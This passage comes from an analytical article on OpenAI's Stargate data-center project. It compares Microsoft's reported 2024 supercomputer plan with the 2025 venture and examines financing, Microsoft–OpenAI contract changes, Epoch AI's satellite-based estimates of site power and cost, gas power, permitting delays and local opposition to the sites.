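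Meyer infers that Microsoft had used its new right and passed on the Stargate Project. That is possible, but the statement also says that Microsoft had approved OpenAI building additional capacity, "primarily for research and training of models". Microsoft may have given general permission rather than turned down a specific offer.

| | 2024 plan | Stargate Project, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Financier | Probably Microsoft | SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX, with SoftBank responsible for the financing |
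| Owner | Presumably Microsoft | A new company, according to the announcement |
| Sites | Several for the whole plan; for Stargate, one building or several close together | Several campuses across the United States, starting in Texas |
| Cost | As much as $100 billion for Stargate; more than $115 billion for all upcoming work | $500 billion, including $100 billion at once |
| Power | Up to 5 GW for Stargate (total facility power) | Not in the announcement; OpenAI later said 10 GW, without saying which measure |
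| Dates | Stargate to launch as early as 2028 and expand until 2030 | Work already under way; spending until about 2029 |

The 2025 project kept the name and the aim of giving OpenAI far more computing power, but not Microsoft's funding or the idea of a single giant machine. Microsoft's sites in Wisconsin and Georgia also stayed outside the new venture. Siegler saw little new in the announcement and called it a "re-gift" of older deals. That description fits the Abilene site, which had been under development for OpenAI since June, but SoftBank's leading role and the $500 billion target were not in the 2024 plan.

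The $100 billion in the 2024 plan was a rough estimate of what one supercomputer would cost. The $100 billion in the 2025 project was the first part of the $500 billion that a different group of investors said it would spend on many buildings. People often treat the two as the same money, and the New York Times article adds to the confusion when it describes Altman as "struggling to secure the $100 billion they needed for Stargate", as though one project had only changed backers. Altman may have seen it that way, but Microsoft had never committed the money, so there was no $100 billion fund to pass from one project to the other.

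### Where the money came from

Musk challenged the announcement almost at once. He wrote on X that the investors "don't actually have the money" and that SoftBank had "well under $10B secured". Altman answered, "Wrong, as you surely know," and invited him to visit the first site, which was already under construction. SoftBank declined to comment. Musk had an obvious interest as the owner of a rival company, but Altman's reply didn't settle the dispute, because construction at a site in Texas wasn't evidence that anyone had raised $100 billion.

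Patel, Knuhtsen and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI Stargate Joint Venture Demystified*, thought both men were partly right. SoftBank had nowhere near enough money for the whole project, but construction had begun, and the first phase, which was only part of the $100 billion, was certain.

The reported contributions support this view. Altman told colleagues that OpenAI and SoftBank would each invest $19 billion, according to The Information, and DCD reports a combined $7 billion from Oracle and MGX. That makes $45 billion, less than half the sum the partners had promised to start spending immediately. DCD notes that SoftBank also invested in OpenAI, which gave OpenAI enough cash to cover its initial share, so SoftBank was indirectly helping to fund both $19 billion contributions.

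Borrowing was supposed to provide much of the rest, but the loans came slowly. In April 2025 SoftBank said it expected to borrow its first $10 billion from the Japanese bank Mizuho and other lenders. In August Bloomberg reported that the venture had still not raised money toward the $500 billion, and attributed the delay to market uncertainty, US trade policy and questions about the value of AI hardware.

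Work at Abilene could continue because it did not depend on the venture's own fundraising. Crusoe secured $15 billion in debt and equity for the site, most of it from two JPMorgan loans totaling $9.6 billion. Oracle agreed to lease the site for 15 years and was in talks to spend as much as $40 billion on Nvidia chips, which it would lease to OpenAI. Under this arrangement, lenders and Oracle pay upfront for the buildings and chips, and OpenAI pays over time to use them.

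OpenAI had wanted more control than that. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI couldn't finance its data centers*, which summarizes a report by The Information, says that OpenAI's staff spent 2025 looking for sites for campuses of 800 MW to 1.2 GW. Executives discussed making Stargate a separate company that would build data centers and lease them back to OpenAI. But they found that OpenAI would pay a significant premium to borrow on its own, and that lenders offered much better terms if a more creditworthy tenant, such as Oracle, signed the lease.

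OpenAI and Oracle then agreed to develop 4.5 GW of capacity at several US sites, reportedly sharing the risk of cost overruns. DCD puts the expanded contract at $300 billion over five years. This averages $60 billion a year, well above OpenAI's annualized revenue of just over $40 billion in July 2026. Oracle's credit made the borrowing cheaper, but the risk remained because Oracle still depends on OpenAI's payments.

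The partners also disagreed about ownership. OpenAI hoped that a 1 GW site in Milam County, Texas, would be the first data center it built itself, but SoftBank wanted to develop and own it. After OpenAI's team made several trips to Japan to negotiate with Son, the two companies compromised in January 2026. Each put $500 million into SB Energy, a SoftBank-backed developer, which would build and operate the campus while OpenAI controlled the design. OpenAI still did not own any data centers at that point.

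Stargate was announced as a $500 billion company, but in practice it has worked more like a shared name for separate deals, each with its own builder and lenders. DCD found in November 2025 that much about the project remained ill-defined, and that some announcements lacked full funding or contract details and coincided with political events such as Trump's visit to the Middle East. Nvidia announced in September 2025 that it intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, but Tom's Hardware later reported that the companies were moving toward a $30 billion share purchase instead.

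OpenAI is nonetheless spending heavily. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company expected to spend $50 billion on computing power in 2026, according to Reuters' *OpenAI projects $50 billion spending on computing power this year, Brockman says* (2026). At that rate, OpenAI would spend the original Stargate's reported $100 billion cost in two years, though the $50 billion covers rented computing as well as any new construction.

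### Microsoft and OpenAI since October 2025

The right of first refusal lasted nine months. On 28 October 2025 the two companies announced a new agreement, which OpenAI (2025) outlined. Microsoft gave up the right, and OpenAI contracted to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. Microsoft also accepted OpenAI's restructuring as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and held roughly 27% of the restructured company.

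This was a safer way for Microsoft to build for OpenAI than the 2024 plan, because OpenAI had now promised to buy a set amount of computing, though it still had to find the money.

The agreement also weakened the AGI clause that Kahn had pointed out in 2024. If OpenAI declared that it had reached AGI, an independent panel would now have to verify the claim, and Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032 even if the panel agreed. If these terms had applied in 2024, Microsoft would have had one less reason to hesitate over Stargate.

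When OpenAI later announced new funding and partners, Microsoft and OpenAI said jointly that the October terms had not changed. The companies amended those terms in late April 2026, as Musk's suit came to trial. Under the new terms, Microsoft remains OpenAI's "primary cloud partner" and OpenAI's products generally come out on Azure first, but OpenAI can now sell all of them through any cloud provider. Amazon quickly moved to offer OpenAI's models. Microsoft's license still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive.

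Microsoft also stopped sharing revenue with OpenAI, while OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, regardless of OpenAI's technological progress. OpenAI's total payments are capped, and The Information put the cap at $38 billion, according to GeekWire.

Microsoft has also reduced its dealings with Oracle. In November 2026, Bloomberg reported that Microsoft had declined to renew a contract for Oracle's AI computing capacity, according to EconoTimes' *Bloomberg Reports Microsoft Is Winding Down Oracle AI Cloud Use*. That contract supported conversational search in Bing, so it was separate from the 2024 arrangement to supply OpenAI from Abilene.

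Microsoft and OpenAI are becoming neighbors at Abilene. In March 2026 OpenAI dropped a plan to expand its campus there. Its head of compute infrastructure, Sachin Katti, said the company "chose to put that additional capacity in other locations". Later that month Crusoe announced that it would build two data centers and a power plant for Microsoft next to OpenAI's campus (O'Brien, 2026, *Microsoft is picking up a Texas data center project OpenAI didn't want*). Katti's explanation is plausible, since OpenAI had more than half a dozen other US sites under development, but the company's trouble borrowing money may also have played a part. In 2024 Microsoft was to pass Oracle's capacity at Abilene on to OpenAI. It is now working directly with Crusoe on the expansion that OpenAI turned down.

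## What has been built, compared with the reported phases

Microsoft and OpenAI publish little about the size of their data centers. When Microsoft opened its Atlanta site in November 2025, it declined to tell The Wall Street Journal (2025) what the site cost or how much electricity it would use, and it refused several requests from DCD for the site's size. Most of the figures that can be compared with the 2024 plan therefore come from outsiders, mainly Epoch AI, which tracks 99 AI data centers.

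### How outsiders measure a data center

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes using satellite images to date each stage of a large data center's construction, from land clearing to finished roofs, and then searching for paperwork. Air-quality permits are especially useful because they list the number and capacity of the backup diesel generators. Grid operators' forecasts and company statements provide further clues.

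The researchers also use the images to estimate power. Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so the cooling equipment outside a building indicates how much computing equipment is inside. The researchers count the cooling units, measure their fans and estimate the capacity from similar products' specifications. At a Google building in Omaha, seven cooling towers implied 210.5 MW of cooling, almost exactly the figure in a permit. When Epoch AI knows the number and type of chips, it uses a more reliable method, multiplying the number of chips by the power each chip's server needs.

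Epoch AI then uses IT power to estimate computing capacity and cost. It works out which chips the owner probably had at the time and converts them to H100-equivalents. For cost, it assumes $38 billion per GW of IT power, with $26 billion for servers and networking and $12 billion for land, buildings and utility works. The cost figures therefore mostly restate the power estimate in dollars and are not independent evidence of what anyone paid.

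About 80% of Epoch AI's estimates of IT power should fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, but larger errors are possible. Its researchers first calculated 1.5 GW for Microsoft's Wisconsin data center, about four times their current figure for its first building, because they had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

Total facility power is typically 20% to 50% higher than IT power, so confusing the two can cause an error as large as the usual measurement error. The developer of OpenAI's site in Shackelford County, Texas, reports 1.4 GW of IT power, which Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) converts to about 2 GW for the whole facility.

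Satellite images also can't show whether the chips inside a finished building are running. In April 2026 Epoch AI counted four of Abilene's eight buildings as operational, with 0.6 GW of facility power. Days later Oracle said 200 MW was operating there, which matches only two buildings. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* now lists the next two buildings as operational from late May, so the April figure should have been about 0.3 GW.

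### Phase 4 and Microsoft's Fairwater sites

The best candidate for phase 4 is Fairwater, Microsoft's campus in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin. This is an inference from its location, date and cost, as neither company has called it phase 4. Summaries of The Information's article reported the location with less certainty than the date and cost.

Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* dates the first land clearing at the site to July 2023, before the article appeared. In January 2025 Microsoft paused the second phase because of "recent changes in technology", according to Global Construction Review's *Microsoft green lights second phase of “world’s most powerful AI” data centre*. Microsoft also gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's new computing capacity that month, but no direct evidence connects the two decisions. Later that year, Microsoft announced in *Made in Wisconsin* that it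 was committing another $4 billion to a second data center of similar size.

Microsoft started up equipment in the first building in April 2026 and announced on 23 June that the building was complete and fully operational. Epoch AI estimates that it has 369 MW of IT power and 446,000 H100-equivalents, at a cost of $14.0 billion. Phase 4 was reported to cost about $10 billion with chips, which is at the bottom of the range given by Epoch AI's usual margin of error.

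Microsoft's own figure for the first data center is much lower, at $3.3 billion, and probably leaves out most of the chips. For a site of this size, Epoch AI's formula estimates a cost of about $4.4 billion for land, construction and utility works and $9.6 billion for servers and networking.

The Atlanta site makes it harder to match what has been built to the reported phases. Microsoft announced its opening on 12 November 2025 and said it would link the site with others, according to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft brings Atlanta-based AI ‘super factory’ online* (2025). Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* lists the first two buildings as operational by October 2025 and the other two by June 2026. It puts the site's total at 636 MW of IT power and 769,000 H100-equivalents, at a cost of $24.1 billion. Epoch AI lists OpenAI only as a "likely" user of both Fairwater sites.

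The Information's 2025 follow-up named Wisconsin and Georgia as the places where Microsoft would first build smaller facilities for OpenAI. If phase 4 covered both, it cost about $38 billion, nearly four times the reported sum. Only the cost of the first Wisconsin building closely matches that sum.

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called that building's computer the world's most powerful when it was completed. Epoch AI estimates that both Atlanta and Abilene had more computing capacity at the time. Smith may have been using another measure, such as how many chips can work together on one job.

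### Phase 5 and the sites planned for 2028

No data center operating today comes close to the 5 GW reported for Stargate. The largest that Epoch AI knew of in late November 2026 was Colossus 2 in Memphis, which belongs to Musk's SpaceXAI and has 1,246 MW of IT power. Its total power, including cooling and other overhead, is about a third of 5 GW.

The table compares the reported phases with the sites that most resemble them. Except for the Ohio campus, the observed figures are Epoch AI's estimates. Figures for unfinished sites are projections. Facility power for the Fairwater sites is assumed to be 1.2 times IT power, Epoch AI's default ratio for the big cloud companies.

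| | Date | Cost | IT power | Total facility power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Phase 4, as reported** | Around 2026 | About $10 billion | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Fairwater Wisconsin, first building | April 2026 | $14.0 billion | 0.37 GW | About 0.4 GW | 446,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | October 2025 to June 2026 | $24.1 billion | 0.64 GW | About 0.8 GW | 769,000 |
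| **Phase 5 (Stargate), as reported** | 2028, expanding to 2030 | As much as $100 billion | Not reported | Up to 5 GW | "Millions" of chips |
| Fairwater Wisconsin, all 11 buildings | Mid-2028 | $85.7 billion | 2.26 GW | About 2.7 GW | 4.5 million |
| Abilene, Texas | November 2026 | $31.2 billion | 0.82 GW | 1.2 GW | 1.0 million |
| Shackelford County, Texas | August 2027 to November 2028 | $53.0 billion | 1.40 GW | About 2.0 GW | 3.6 million |
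| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | End of 2028 | $66.3 billion | 1.75 GW | 2.2 GW | 5.1 million |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | End of 2028 | $34.2 billion | 0.90 GW | 1.3 GW | 2.6 million |
| Pike County, Ohio | First 0.8 GW in 2028, the rest by 2032 | Up to $500 billion | About 8 GW | About 10 GW of planned generation | Not estimated |

The closest match for phase 5 is an expanded Fairwater site in Wisconsin, which is not part of the Stargate Project. Microsoft owns it, OpenAI probably uses it, and Epoch AI expects its cost to reach $85.7 billion in 2028. Its power capacity would still be only a little over half of 5 GW. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* ranks it first among planned sites where construction has begun.

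The 2028 date for Fairwater looks optimistic. Epoch AI expects the second building to start operating in February 2027, but Microsoft plans to complete it in 2028. Epoch AI also allows two years for the nine buildings after that, though the first building took two years and nine months from land clearing to operation. Local officials have, however, supported a very large campus. The village board had approved up to 15 data centers by June 2026, according to Lehr (2026) in *Microsoft Finishes Constructing Mount Pleasant Data Center, Plans More*. In October village planners backed a revised plan for fewer buildings with more than 5.8 million square feet of space, according to Casey (2026) in *Microsoft Shrinks Data Center Count, Grows Footprint In Mount Pleasant*.

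Abilene is the only Stargate Project site in the table that is running. Oracle said on 10 September that it had delivered six of the eight buildings to OpenAI, totalling 618 MW. The last two may open in November, but that date is Epoch AI's estimate based on the pace of earlier construction.

Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* places that campus 20 km from Abilene. By late 2028, the two campuses together would have 2.2 GW of IT power and cost about $84 billion. The Information had reported that Stargate might consist of several data centers close together. This pair would fit that description about as well as Fairwater does, except that Oracle owns the chips.

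The other two Stargate Project sites in the table are at earlier stages. In June 2026 the New Mexico campus had no completed roofs, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*. In July two of the four buildings at Port Washington were about half roofed, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Wisconsin*. Epoch AI based its completion dates for both sites partly on regulatory filings, and for New Mexico it added a year to the date in the filing.

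OpenAI had three more Stargate sites under way in April. The site in Milam County, Texas, is planned to have 1.2 GW of facility power, and the one in Saline Township, Michigan, 1.4 GW. The site in Lordstown, Ohio, is mainly a server factory and will probably have no more than 0.3 GW. The builders held a groundbreaking in Michigan in June, and *Walbridge breaks ground on $16B Stargate data center* (Obando, 2026) puts the project's price at $16 billion. At Epoch AI's rates, that would cover the buildings but not the chips.

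Together, the seven sites would have more than 9 GW of facility power, nearly twice what the original Stargate would have needed. If its partners finish these sites, OpenAI should have more computing power than the 2024 plan described. Collins (2026) reports in *OpenAI is spending $30 billion* that the company also plans a 3.2 GW data center in Georgia.

### What $100 billion would buy

Epoch AI's cost estimate also makes it possible to check whether the reported price of Stargate fits its reported power:

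$100 billion ÷ $38 billion per GW ≈ 2.6 GW of IT power

2.6 GW × 1.2 to 1.4 ≈ 3.2 to 3.7 GW of total facility power

The multipliers are Epoch AI's default ratios of facility to IT power. At the same rates, a 5 GW facility would cost about $136 billion to $158 billion, so the reported budget was probably too small for the full campus. The budget and the 5 GW figure may describe different stages, since the companies expected to need 5 GW only toward the end of the expansion in 2030. Microsoft might also have saved money by using its own chips. Rising chip prices are a less likely explanation, because Epoch AI finds that the cost of AI chips per watt has barely changed over time.

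On-site power plants would widen the gap. Crusoe's chief executive, Chase Lochmiller, told Stanford students that the company's data centers cost $19.2 billion per GW, including their gas plants but not chips, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*. Cleanview, which tracks data centers and power projects, puts the usual cost of a building with power but no chips at $9 billion to $11 billion. If Lochmiller's figure is per GW of IT power, using it in place of Epoch AI's $12 billion for construction raises the total to about $45 billion per GW, and the $100 billion would buy 2.2 GW.

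### Why one machine became several campuses

The 1 to 2 GW limit that OpenAI's Keith Heyde put on training sites comes from the distance between racks, which increases as a single-story data center grows. A second story would bring racks closer together, but Heyde told DCD that future racks might weigh 6,000 to 7,000 pounds, which makes such buildings difficult to design. Microsoft still built two stories in Atlanta to shorten the distances.

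Training across several campuses offers a way around the limit. In one common method, data parallelism, each campus holds a copy of the model and trains it on different data, and the campuses then combine their updates. The heaviest communication stays within each campus. Google has said it trained Gemini 1 Ultra across several data center clusters. Heyde said OpenAI's methods had relaxed the limits on distance over the previous year, and he was now considering clusters spread across a country.

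Microsoft is also linking distant sites so they can work together, using a dedicated optical network described in Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft’s Fairwater Atlanta and the Rise of the Distributed AI Supercomputer*. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* outlines a 10 GW training run across 23 sites on a 4,800 km fiber network. Nobody has shown that a run of that size would work, but the design makes a single 5 GW campus look unnecessary.

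Separate campuses also make it easier to find electricity. Alistair Spears, who manages Microsoft's Azure infrastructure, told The Wall Street Journal that spreading demand lets the company grow without overloading any one utility's grid.

The Ohio campus might seem like a return to the single giant site. In August 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a 20-year lease with SB Energy for about 8 GW of IT power in Pike County, on and around the grounds of a former uranium enrichment plant. The often-quoted 10 GW is the project's planned electricity generation. Even 8 GW is at least four times Heyde's preferred size for a training site.

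The lease shows that OpenAI is willing to put far more than 2 GW in one place, but not that it wants a single machine that large. OpenAI says it will use the site for both training and its products, so many separate jobs could share it. OpenAI expects only the first 800 MW in 2028, about as much as Abilene has now, and construction will continue through 2032. Heyde's limit applies to chips working closely together on one training run, and a larger campus can hold several such groups.

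The campus would also cost far more than the 2024 plan. Nelson reports in *OpenAI Signs 20-Year Lease at Nvidia-Backed Data Center Development in Pike County* that the New York Times puts its possible cost at $500 billion. At Epoch AI's rate, 8 GW would cost about $300 billion. Deutscher (2026) reports in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* that the power plant alone would cost $33 billion and the transmission lines $4.2 billion.

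SB Energy has to pay for much of this years before it receives any rent, because OpenAI starts paying only as it receives finished capacity. Nvidia is therefore supporting the first 4.25 GW. If OpenAI fails to pay, Nvidia will generally cover the difference between a guaranteed minimum lease value and what the owners recover from a new tenant or a sale. Data Center Frontier's *PORTS-Pike Takes Shape as an 8-GW AI Infrastructure Model* puts the cap on these payments at $105 billion, slightly more than the reported cost of the original Stargate.

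Much of the project still lacks permits and financing. The developer plans to start building a first gas plant in early 2027. That plant would generate up to 2 GW, less than a quarter of the planned gas generation. In July Ohio's environmental agency found an application for a water-quality certificate incomplete and asked for more information. The 800 MW due in 2028 is more likely to arrive on time than the rest, because it can largely use existing power lines.

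### What slowed construction

OpenAI's partners chose to build their own power plants because connecting to the grid had become slow. In Northern Virginia, the wait grew from two years to as much as seven, according to Cleanview. The most efficient gas turbines also had waits of up to seven years, so for Abilene, Crusoe bought smaller ones derived from jet engines.

On-site generation worked well at first. Crusoe finished Abilene's first two buildings about a year after it began building them, faster than any other project Cleanview had measured. Then power and cooling faults took the site offline for days at a time during its first winter, The Information reported. Crusoe had planned to finish the next two buildings in March 2026, but they still weren't online in June. By then, Amazon's grid-powered data center for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, had overtaken Abilene, passing 1 GW in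 March.

Gas has become central to the Stargate Project. Abilene combines on-site gas with grid power, and the Shackelford campus will use gas engines. The New Mexico site will have up to 2.45 GW of fuel cells, which produce electricity from natural gas without burning it. The main exceptions are the Michigan site, which will use grid power, and Port Washington, whose developer promises 70% of its power from solar, wind and batteries. None of the sites uses a dedicated nuclear plant, although Microsoft and OpenAI had considered nuclear power for the 2024 plan. Chris Malone of OpenAI told DCD that small reactors and fusion belonged to the "longer-term horizon".

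Gas plants need permits and pipelines, which add delays. In March 2026 New Mexico's Land Office blocked a pipeline to the campus there. Texas stopped approving data center gas plants for two months in the fall, then on 19 November issued a permit for 620 engines totaling 2,582 MW at Shackelford, according to Thomas's *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant* (2026). An earlier permit had covered less than half of what the campus needs. The timing helped OpenAI because the state's incoming governor, Gina Hinojosa, had promised to pause new data center permits but said she couldn't stop projects that already had them.

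Opposition has grown elsewhere too. Lordstown has banned future data centers, and residents have fought the Michigan project. *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that voters approved dozens of ballot measures to limit AI infrastructure in the November 2026 elections. Two days later, OpenAI promised to publish construction plans and noise projections before building, and to stop using nondisclosure agreements that hide details of its projects. It also repeated a pledge to pay for the electricity and grid upgrades its data centers need.

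Radar Digital's *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI executives met the day after the elections to discuss whether to revise the computing capacity they expect in 2027. As of 6 November, they had not announced any cuts or delays.
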